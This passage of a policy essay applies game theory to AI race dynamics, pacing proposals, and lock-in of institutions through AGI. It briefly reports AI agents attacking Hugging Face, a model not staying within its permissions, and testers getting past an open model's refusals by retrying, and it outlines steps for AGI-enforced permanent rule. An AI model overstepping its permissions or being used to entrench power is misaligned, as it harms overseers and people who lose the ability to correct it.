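Suppose two developers, A and B, have both built the system in the running example. Together they can earn as much as the single company could, which is 12 on average if they wait for the researchers and 9 if they deploy now. If they make the same choice, they share the market equally. If only one deploys now, it takes the whole market, because customers build its system into their own products and won't switch later.

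| | B waits | B deploys now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 9 |
| A deploys now | A gets 9, B gets 0 | A gets 4.5, B gets 4.5 |

If A expects B to wait, A gets 9 by deploying and 6 by waiting. If A expects B to deploy, A gets 4.5 by deploying and nothing by waiting. A therefore does better by deploying in either case, and so does B. Each ends up with 4.5 instead of the 6 it would have had if both had waited. Together they lose the whole option value of 3, getting 9 instead of 12, because the researchers finish their work next year, too late for either to use it.

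### What a penalty changes

Now suppose a company has to pay a penalty, such as a fine or a higher insurance premium, if it deploys before the researchers finish.

| Penalty | Best choice if the rival waits | Best choice if the rival deploys | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Deploy | Deploy | Both deploy |
| Between 3 and 4.5 | Wait | Deploy | Both wait, or both deploy |
| Above 4.5 | Wait | Wait | Both wait |

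If the penalty for early deployment is above 3, a company that breaks a joint wait gets less than the 6 it would have had by waiting. If the penalty is above 4.5, deploying alongside the rival loses money, so waiting is better in every case. If the government catches only half of early deployments, it has to double the penalty to get the same effect.

Between 3 and 4.5, each company wants to do whatever the other does. With a penalty of 4, for example, both get 6 if they wait and only 0.5 if they deploy. They agree on which outcome is better, but a company that waits alone gets nothing, so each needs assurance that the other will wait too. If A thinks B will wait with probability *q*, A should wait when:

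6*q* > 5*q* + 0.5 × (1 − *q*)

This is true when *q* is above one-third. With a penalty of 3.25, A would have to be 83 percent sure. A government could therefore raise the penalty or send inspectors to confirm that neither company is preparing a launch. If the penalty is below 3, inspectors alone won't help, because A would deploy even if it were certain that B was waiting.

### Preemption

Companies can usually choose among many dates, and each may try to move just before the other. Economists call this *preemption*. Imagine that two firms can adopt a machine that gets cheaper every year. The firm that adopts second always gets 5, while the value of adopting first depends on the date:

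| Year of first adoption | Value to the first firm | Value to the second firm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |

A firm that adopts first does best in year 4, when it gets 8. But if A plans to adopt then, B can adopt in year 3 and get 7 instead of the 5 it would get by being second. A can anticipate this and adopt in year 2. Neither firm wants to go earlier, because being first in year 1 is worse than being second. The first firm therefore gets 5 instead of 8, the same as the second. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption makes two rivals' profits equal in this way, though the result does not hold in general for more than two.

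Fudenberg and Tirole also found that two firms may both wait if the gain from moving first is small enough. For example, if adopting together in year 6 would give each firm a payoff of 9, neither would want to adopt earlier for a payoff of 8.

The gain from moving first depends partly on how quickly a rival can respond. In the two-developer example, if B could follow A at once, A would get only 4.5 by deploying early and would do better to wait and get 6. Without a penalty, A does better by deploying first only if it can permanently win more than a third of B's half of the market before B responds.

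A rival that is clearly behind may also be less of a threat. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found that even a tiny head start can be enough to keep rivals out of a patent race if a firm that is behind cannot leapfrog the leader. A leader in that position has less reason to hurry.

Other economists have combined preemption with the theory of investment under uncertainty, in which a single firm often waits until a project is worth much more than it costs. A rival can push the firm to invest sooner, but doesn't always. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* studies two firms in a market that grows unpredictably. If demand is very volatile, or if the market's average growth rate is close to the interest rate on safe investments, the firms invest together at the best time for society, because waiting is so valuable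 that neither wants to end it by investing early. Otherwise, they invest at the wrong time. Helen Weeds found in 2002 that two rivals may wait longer than a single firm would, because each fears starting a race.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can lead companies to deploy AI too early or too late. They may rush to get the advantage of being first, especially if their systems are technically similar, or they may wait because each hopes to learn from the other's mistakes. Rivalry therefore reduces the value of waiting most when the first mover can keep the customers it wins, and may reduce it only a little when followers can catch up easily.

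### When fewer options are better

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can sometimes gain by limiting their own choices, because others will respond to the limit. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this may decide not to attack.

Suppose the penalty is 4 and the two developers don't trust each other, so both are about to deploy and get 0.5 each. A then rents out, for the whole year, the computers it would need to serve customers. B can see that A can no longer deploy. B would get 5 by deploying and 6 by waiting, so it waits, and A also gets 6, which is 5.5 more than it would have got by keeping the option to deploy.

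Without the penalty, B would respond to the same step by deploying and taking the whole market. A would instead need a conditional commitment to wait as long as B waits and deploy as soon as B does. If A can respond quickly enough, B gets 6 by waiting and 4.5 by deploying, so it waits. Anthropic moved toward this kind of commitment when it made its promises to delay development depend partly on its rivals.

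The usual advice to stay flexible can backfire when rivals can react. A company might keep a launch team ready in case its researchers finish early, but to a rival it would look ready to launch, and the rival might speed up its own work. Flexibility is most useful in areas such as flood planning, where keeping several options open has no effect on how fast the sea rises.

Planners can often reassure a rival and keep some flexibility by committing only to what worries the rival. A company could give up the ability to launch this year and still change its safety tests or the design of its product. Even this narrow commitment would stop it from launching if good news arrived after six months. Commitments can also be dangerous when both sides make them, as when two countries each promise never to back down and may then both have to follow through.

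### Acting too soon with good intentions

Someone may also act too soon even when nobody is trying to get ahead. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) considered a group whose members all want what is best for everyone and can each take an important step alone. If each member relies on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best. They called this the *unilateralist's curse*.

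Suppose five governments could each cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, that doing so would cause serious harm, and that each government independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one acts is 41 percent. With twenty governments, it would be 88 percent. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this problem to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the government that acts is likely to be the one that most underestimated the harm.

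*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the argument, proposes a principle that discourages people from acting alone in such cases. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist’s curse* lists three ways to apply it: making the decision as a group, discussing it with the others before acting, or adopting a norm of deferring to them. The table shows what different group rules would do if each government also had a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a safe plan harmful.

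| Who has to judge the plan safe | Chance that a harmful plan goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a safe plan |
|---|---|---|
| Any one government | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

A majority vote greatly reduces both kinds of mistake, while requiring unanimity makes one less likely and the other more likely. The benefit of voting depends on the governments making independent mistakes. If all five relied on the same faulty study, the chance of going ahead with a harmful plan would be 10 percent under every rule.

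Actors who can't hold a vote can still learn from what others have done. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* argues that actors suffer less from the unilateralist's curse if they treat other people's inaction as evidence. Suppose a government initially thinks a plan is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and its own favourable study raises the probability that it is safe to 90 percent. If it learns that one equally competent government studied the plan and rejected it, the probability falls back to 50 percent. If four did so, it falls to about 0.1 percent. This works only if the others really did consider the plan, and they may instead have been too busy or have been waiting for someone else to go first.

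Deferring to others can also block good acts. A scientist who publishes evidence of a hidden danger may be acting against the wishes of everyone else who knows about it. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes this objection and points out that Bostrom and his co-authors conceded that the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle. The objection is strongest for reversible acts, because society can try them and keep the ones that work. It is weaker for irreversible acts, since the five governments can usually approve a safe plan later but can't take back a harmful one. Planners should therefore seek wider agreement for steps that are harder to undo, without giving one cautious member a permanent veto.

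### Models of the race to build AI

The possibility of a shared disaster gives AI companies a reason to slow down that ordinary competitors don't have, but it may not be enough. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In their model, if more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

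When enough companies are racing to build AGI, they continue even though each would lose on average by winning. Suppose five companies are in a race with a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every company loses 100, and the winner gets 50 if there is no catastrophe. The winner's average payoff is 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. But a company that drops out still faces an expected loss of 40, because the other four carry on. If its presence hardly affects the risk, staying in gives it a one-in-five chance of winning, which raises its expected payoff by 0.2 × 0.6 × 50 = 6.

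Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that giving each company more resources always speeds up AGI. The extra resources make AGI safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they add that a company can slow its rivals by convincingly committing to go slower itself, and that a cautious government project could have a similar effect.

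In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that risk disaster by developing more advanced technology and can't restart once they stop. If each sees at once when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where the extra profit from pulling ahead no longer justifies the risk, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the rival finds out only after a delay, it keeps going in the meantime, so the company that stopped falls behind and is still exposed to the danger. Both may then race until disaster strikes, even though both would prefer to stop.

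Faster news that a rival has stopped doesn't always help if the companies distrust each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, racing leads to disaster after one year on average (taking their unit of time as a year), and each company thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive, the companies might both stop at the start, or they might race forever. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they always race, because each would rather continue until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first is worthwhile only if the news arrives within about seven months. The figures are invented, but the example suggests that inspections should report quickly to reassure anyone.

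Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, then allowed companies to slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when the most advanced company gets ahead of it. The results resemble those for the penalty in the two-developer example:

- If the danger is low, the companies race.
- If it is moderate, they may either race or keep pace with safety research.
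- If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but keeping pace is.

Companies are more likely to keep pace with safety research when that research is faster and when they are more patient. They are less likely to do so when they can hide new capabilities, because a company can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Suppose racing together would raise both companies' profits by 20 percent a year, and safety research advances half as fast as the companies can. Keeping pace with it would halve their profit growth to 10 percent, so both would be better off keeping pace if racing carried a risk of disaster above roughly 10 percent a year, though each might still be tempted to pull ahead alone.

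In both of their models, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies know how great the danger is. If the companies disagree about the danger, the most optimistic one may keep racing and lead the others to do the same, much as the government that most underestimates the harm is the one that acts. The companies in these models also care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that keeping pace would be easier if the companies considered the harm to everyone else.

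An experiment gives some support to the idea that rivalry itself causes risk-taking. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Their choices depended on their early habits, the other player's behaviour and their fear of falling behind, as well as their attitudes to risk. But each player's unsafe choices put only that player at risk, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one player's choice could ruin both.

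### Attempts to slow down together

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. As Fudenberg and Koh report, he replied "I think so". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed, but said it was very hard to enforce such an agreement. If they meant it, their companies need assurance that rivals would also pause more than they need arguments for pausing.

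In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed slowing down without stopping. He gave two reasons. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thought the pause that others had proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

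1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Hassabis and Elon Musk also expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back what they developed. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow development.

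Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance.

Even so, the two countries announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI later that month. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the subject "super intelligence", while the Chinese government called it "AI".

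On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that a summit in Shenzhen later that month would advance the US-China dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He did not mention any limit on how fast either could develop AI.

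Also in November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. He noted that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies had signed in September, recommended similar steps. Because the accord is voluntary, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself.

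Evaluators and incident reports can show each side what the other is doing, but they don't add a penalty for moving first. In the two-developer example, this information helps only if moving early already carries a penalty of at least 3. Fear of a disaster might be enough of a penalty for companies that think one is likely. For other companies, the penalty would probably have to come from a law.

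### The case against slowing down

Many opponents of a slowdown argue that China won't slow down if American companies do. Amodei accepts part of this argument and rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that a slowdown doesn't let it overtake the United States. These restrictions would give American companies more time but also make it harder to persuade China that the aim is shared safety.

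Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the competition with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. If they are right that being first brings no decisive advantage, the figure of 9 for a lone mover is too high. If it were below 6, joint waiting would be stable without a penalty. A government that mistakenly believes in a decisive advantage will still act on that belief, so changing the belief could do as much to make waiting stable as changing the rewards.

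Other critics worry more about power at home. Fudenberg and Koh cite warnings by the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz that government intervention could mainly protect the companies that already lead. The Civitas Institute, an American policy institute, similarly argues that shielding established companies from competition, whether through mergers or regulation, leads to stagnation and serves the public poorly. It would rather see well-informed customers choose between competing AI products. Its position contradicts the suggestion that fewer companies would make the race safer.

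Competition protects people best when a bad product harms those who buy it, because they can switch to another. It works less well against a disaster that would also affect everyone who chose a safer product. The concern that rules could shield established companies from competitors is still a good reason to write those rules carefully. A government could, for example, limit only the most capable models and leave smaller companies free to catch up.

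Some critics think Amodei's proposals are too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic pushes others to develop AI faster by trying to lead the industry to set a good example on safety. Amodei acknowledges this effect but thinks his company's record justifies the strategy. Even a cautious developer that stays in front may therefore make everyone else believe they have less time.

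## Choices that could bind all later generations

If one country or company builds advanced AI far ahead of everyone else, it might keep its lead permanently. Most bad decisions do limited damage because somebody eventually corrects them. Suppose a bad law costs a country $1 billion a year, and later governments have a 5 percent chance each year of repealing it. On average, the law will last 20 years and cost $20 billion. If nobody can ever repeal it, it will cost $1 billion a year for as long as the country exists, even if later governments see the problem.

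Ordinary cost-benefit analysis treats a permanent loss as little worse than one that lasts a century, because economists *discount* future losses, counting them for less the later they come. At a rate of 3 percent a year, losing $1 trillion a thousand years from now counts as losing 15 cents today. Losing $1 every year forever counts as losing about $33 today, and the first century accounts for 95 percent of that. A loss that never ends therefore counts as only about 5 percent worse than one that stops after 100 years.

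Some discounting is justified, for example because an extra dollar will matter less to later people if they are richer. But that is no reason to ignore people whom the decision itself would make poor or unfree. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about the right rate is a reason to use a low one for the distant future. If 1 percent and 5 percent are equally likely to be right, a loss in 200 years should count about 25 times as much as it would at their average of 3 percent. A standard discount rate gives later generations almost no weight, so planners who think a choice could be permanent need to decide for themselves how much those generations matter.

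### How an institution could last for a very long time

Rulers have often tried to determine the future, but they die, they can't precisely choose their successors' values, and the institutions they leave behind change. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these limits. The philosopher William MacAskill restates and extends their argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

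Finnveden and his co-authors count a feature of the world as locked in from a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. By this definition, a country could be locked in because a ruler who was free to reform it at any time in a thousand-year reign would never want to. The country could also keep changing, as long as its eventual course had become far more predictable.

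Their argument is easiest to follow for a single dominant power that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely.

| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Train an AGI to understand the constitution, with enforcing it as its goal | A reliable way to give an AGI a goal, and a constitution that works in situations its authors never imagined |
| Put that AGI in charge, or build all police and military AI to obey the constitution | Machines that do most of the work of soldiers and police, and no rival strong enough to interfere |
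| Prevent anyone from building police or military AI with other loyalties | Close surveillance of everyone who could build it |
| Store copies of the AGI in several places | Places that no single disaster or attack could destroy together |
| Run the original copy from time to time to check that its successors still have the same goal | An original that nobody has tampered with and that can make sense of a changed world |

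Keeping copies is the easiest part. Suppose there are five, each with a 1 percent chance of being lost in any year, and any lost copies are replaced from the remaining ones at the end of the year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all five in any given year is 1 in 10 billion. Over a million years, it is 1 in 10,000.

The checks are harder. MacAskill compares them to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. But Madison's ghost would have to learn about the internet before he could rule on it, and what he learned might change his views.

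Nobody can yet do the first step reliably. GPT-6.1 Astra reportedly didn't reliably stay within its permissions, which is a much simpler task than enforcing a constitution for centuries. If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of success and they were independent, the chance of completing all of them would be 33 percent. The real chance would probably be higher, since a government that could manage the first step would find the others easier.

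Two rival powers could do something similar by treaty if each could verify that the other's police and military AI would obey the treaty. Values could also persist without a constitution. MacAskill imagines Stalin making AI copies of himself and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them. Governments might choose the preferences of the next generation, or people might make their own beliefs unchangeable to prove their loyalty to a religion or party.

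### Power, space and the standing of AI systems

MacAskill thinks several decisions of this kind could come within a few years of each other, because AGI might greatly speed up invention. One is how far to let power concentrate. The leaders of a dominant government could keep power indefinitely without planning that far ahead. If they could secure it for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this *lock-in escape velocity*.

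Whether a government can keep power indefinitely depends on how quickly its risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 percent in each period, the government has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten periods and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves each period, from 10 percent to 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the government has about an 81 percent chance of never falling.

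Another decision is who gets the resources of space. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first might keep it indefinitely. "Finders keepers" would then favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, while an auction would favour whoever was richest. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI starts to improve itself rapidly. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy would probably take only minutes or hours of the sun's total output. However, one hour of that output equals roughly two billion years of humanity's present energy use, so his timeline depends on enormous industrial growth.

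In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They considered whether the US could use that lead to lock rivals out of space, and how those rivals might respond, such as by jamming signals or striking launch sites.

A third group of decisions concerns AI systems themselves. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) lists the treatment and legal rights of digital beings among the matters that people could settle permanently after AGI arrives. Granting AI systems too many rights or too few could be hard to reverse. If a government gave them the vote, their owners could make millions more of them, and the new voters might never agree to give up their rights. If the government treated them all as property and some turned out to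 be able to suffer, industries would have a reason to deny that suffering.

The values of AI systems could also persist without anyone intending it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* examines what would follow if the behaviour of current models carried over to future ones by default. This could happen if, for example, developers train new models on text that older ones wrote. A company might then choose a model's manner for one product and find it years later in systems that advise governments.

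### Reasons to doubt that anything would last

The writer Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on Cold Takes, he calls lock-in a weak point of his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

Past attempts to make political arrangements permanent have a poor record. England and Scotland signed a Treaty of Perpetual Peace in 1502 and were at war by 1513. Hitler claimed his Reich would last a thousand years, and it lasted twelve. Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in 2009 that national constitutions written since 1789 had typically lasted about 19 years.

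A constitution with a 50 percent chance of lasting 19 years has about a 1 in 28 chance of failing in any year. To have a 95 percent chance of lasting a million years, an institution would need a yearly chance of failing of about 1 in 20 million, or 700,000 times lower. To have the same chance of lasting a thousand years, long enough to bind about forty generations, it would need a yearly chance of failing about 700 times lower than the constitution's.

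MacAskill replies that constant change in the past doesn't show that change will continue, just as a roulette ball bounces unpredictably before it settles in one slot. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died and their children thought differently, and AGI could remove both causes. This is a good answer to the claim that history rules out permanence, but it doesn't show that AGI would make an institution 700 times more reliable, let alone 700,000 times.

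Attempts to destroy a set of beliefs have been more successful than attempts to preserve one. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III began a crusade against them in 1209 that killed about 200,000 people, and their faith had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It has not returned, even though the popes have since lost most of their political power.

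Competition could also keep a choice from binding later generations, since a government that refuses to change may fall behind one that adapts. MacAskill replies that a dominant power would have no serious competitors, and that several powers could each keep their share if defence were much easier than attack. In the past, defenders' advantages have been temporary, as when castles protected their owners only until attackers had better cannon. Nobody knows whether the distances between stars would make a defensive advantage last.

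Values might also drift, or something unforeseen might bring the regime down. Comparing each new AI system with the original would limit drift if the comparison were reliable. Better forecasting could prevent some disasters. Surprises from new technology would stop once people had discovered everything important, but until then the regime would have to survive what might be the fastest period of invention in history, when new weapons and ideas could appear every month.

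MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how good the future will be, mostly through something other than human extinction or an AI takeover. He is not confident that anything will become permanent, and the estimate is a personal judgement. Readers who doubt that AGI will arrive this century have reason to use a lower figure. Even a much lower figure would deserve attention from anyone who gives later generations substantial weight.

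### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

If a choice might be permanent, that is a reason to delay it. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill argues that earlier generations made terrible moral mistakes without noticing, and that people today are probably doing the same. He concludes that we should give a lot of weight to "moral option value", the value of being able to act on better moral views later. In February 2026 he similarly warned the podcaster Robert Wiblin that locking in today's best guesses could make errors permanent before anyone can see them.

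As with any option, this one has value only if later people learn something relevant and are free to act on it.

MacAskill's most ambitious proposal of this kind is the *long reflection*. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes a description in which humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero. Perhaps 10 billion people would then spend tens of thousands of years working out what is valuable before settling other stars or committing civilisation to a single path.

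One commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* defends a long delay with Bostrom's older argument that it is worth spending millennia to reduce existential risk by a couple of percent. If civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years would take up 0.001 percent of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it improved the rest by more than about 0.001 percent. Bostrom's calculations about when to launch superintelligence lead to a very different answer because they include only people alive today, nearly all of whom would die during such a delay.

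The arithmetic also depends on people being able to stop for 10,000 years without creating new dangers. Another commenter calls the long reflection "utterly impractical and unrealistic" without major changes in how people behave. A third worries that it would be too slow for its conclusions to matter.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Long reflection*, people would almost certainly have to make large irreversible decisions to get the risk of extinction close to zero. They might need to set up a world government or decide who can leave the solar system, but these are questions the reflection was supposed to answer.

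Forethought gives an example of this conflict. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that terrorists will kill everyone with biological weapons this century. A strong world government would remove that risk, but it would permanently make the future 5 percent less valuable by reducing diversity and increasing authoritarian control. If a free future is worth 100, refusing the world government is worth 0.99 × 100 = 99, and accepting it is worth 95. Accepting it would be better only if the risk of extinction were above 5 percent.

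A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post making the same case, replies that most lock-ins with lasting effects would make the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been. Anyone trying to prevent existential catastrophes should already be trying to prevent those lock-ins. If so, cases like the 5 percent loss are uncommon, but it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that only a powerful world government could stop everyone from acting for so long, and that people living under it might come to prefer the pause and never end it. Open debate would also be difficult under a government strong enough to stop anyone from leaving.

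Toby Ord's version in *The Precipice* (2020) is easier to defend. He thought people needed to be confident enough about the broad direction before taking each bold step they might not be able to undo, but didn't need to finish the reflection before doing anything else. This requires no 10,000-year pause and lets people take reversible steps in the meantime.

MacAskill has since moved towards a more general goal. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) objects that almost nobody has described what should come after superintelligence. He uses *viatopia* for a society that has not chosen its final form but is in a good position to choose, because the risk of catastrophe is low and many moral views can flourish.

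### How much to trust later deciders

Suppose people today could agree on an acceptable but far from ideal settlement, such as a permanent division of space among existing countries. It is worth 40. If they leave the matter open, the result is worth 100 if later deciders choose well and −60 if they choose badly. When the chance that they choose well is *p*, leaving the matter open is better if:

100*p* − 60 × (1 − *p*) > 40

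This is true when *p* is above 62.5 percent. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| | Settlement now | Later deciders choose well | Later deciders choose badly | Leave open if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 100 | −60 | 62.5% |
| The settlement is worse than it looks | 10 | 100 | −60 | 44% |
| A binding rule prevents the worst choices | 40 | 100 | 0 | 40% |
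| The same rule also prevents some of the best | 40 | 80 | 0 | 50% |

A rule against the worst choices is valuable even if it has drawbacks. When *p* is 60 percent, leaving the matter open is worth 36 without the rule and 48 with the version that has greater drawbacks, so the rule makes it reasonable to wait.

Leaving a decision to wise successors can fail because someone else may take it from them. Suppose later deciders would choose well 75 percent of the time, but a small group has a 20 percent chance of seizing power first and would choose badly. The overall chance of a good choice is then 0.8 × 0.75 = 60 percent, which is too low. Delay may also give such a group more time to organise. The case for leaving a matter open is therefore strongest when power is widely shared and likely to stay that way.

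People today also have to decide what counts as choosing well. A fair test is whether later deciders would have good information, hear opposing arguments and answer to the people affected, which someone can judge without knowing what they will decide. People may be tempted to ask instead whether later deciders would choose as they would, but that test is less fair. A slave-owning government in 1750 would probably have thought that successors who abolished slavery had chosen badly, and it might have accepted a poor settlement to prevent abolition.

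### Rules that keep the future open

Germany's 1949 constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity, because the Nazis had used legal powers to end democracy. The rule removes one option from voters to protect their ability to make other choices.

A rule such as a ban on abolishing elections would count as lock-in under Finnveden and his co-authors' definition if it made the long-run outcome much more certain. Some advocates of reflection openly accept that they are proposing lock-in. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk Reduction?* argues that people may have only a short time to lock in good conditions for reflection. But a ban on abolishing elections would leave later voters far more choice than a permanent state religion would, because they could still decide almost everything else.

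People can also protect the wrong thing from later change. The US Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves. Because this protection had an end date, Congress could ban the trade from January 1, 1808, but by then traders had brought in tens of thousands more people as slaves.

In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living, and calculated from death rates that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that regular expiry would make property insecure and cause violent struggles over what should replace the old laws.

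A *sunset clause* applies Jefferson's idea to a single law by giving it an expiry date, like the one on the delivery robots' permission. But legislators often renew such laws. The US Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. An expiry date guarantees another decision, but the people who benefit from the current rules may have the most influence over that decision.

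Forethought suggests a temporary ban on settling space or acquiring resources there. It also suggests that major international laws on digital rights and space resources include clauses requiring governments to reauthorise them. MacAskill cautions in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) that his proposals "aren't deeply vetted".

A temporary ban on space settlement is much more promising than a temporary permission because it would leave the choice open when it expired. When a permission expired, the settlers would already be there, and governments on Earth might be unable to remove them. Sunset clauses therefore work better on bans on irreversible acts than on permissions for them. A ban would still need enforcement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but any member can leave with a year's notice.

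People can stop obeying a constitution, even one that forbids amendment. Crowds in East Germany did this in 1989, and many soldiers and police officers were unwilling to stop them. An AGI that enforced a constitution perfectly would make this impossible. Anyone who used an AGI to protect even a very good rule would need to include a way for people to change the rule, and make sure that the AGI could not block it.

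## Two decisions worked through: releasing a model's weights and building mirror-image bacteria

A developer that publishes an AI model's weights can't take them back, and a laboratory that built a bacterium from mirror-image molecules might not be able to undo that either. Planners can ask the same questions about both decisions: what reversal would take, what they could learn by waiting, when they have to decide, which signs to watch, how to act without committing, what they would lose by delaying, and what rivals will do. The answers support a fairly firm conclusion about the bacteria but only a conditional one about the weights.

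### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and enough computing power can run the model, retrain it for another purpose or give copies to others.

A developer that keeps the weights private can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. The developer can first train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often reverse that training. When DeepSeek's open model V4-Pro refused some hacking tasks, AISI's testers got past the refusals just by trying again a few times.

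Publishing a model's weights takes options away from the developer but gives options to thousands of other people, so the advice to keep options open doesn't settle whether to publish. Users can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, adapt it to their work and keep it for as long as they like. The benefits agency whose supplier will end support after 36 months would not face that deadline if it ran its own copy of an open model. Outside researchers can also study the weights directly, as some AISI staff do.

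Open models can also be much cheaper, which helps attackers as well as defenders. At advertised prices, one long simulated attack costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 (an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai), and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

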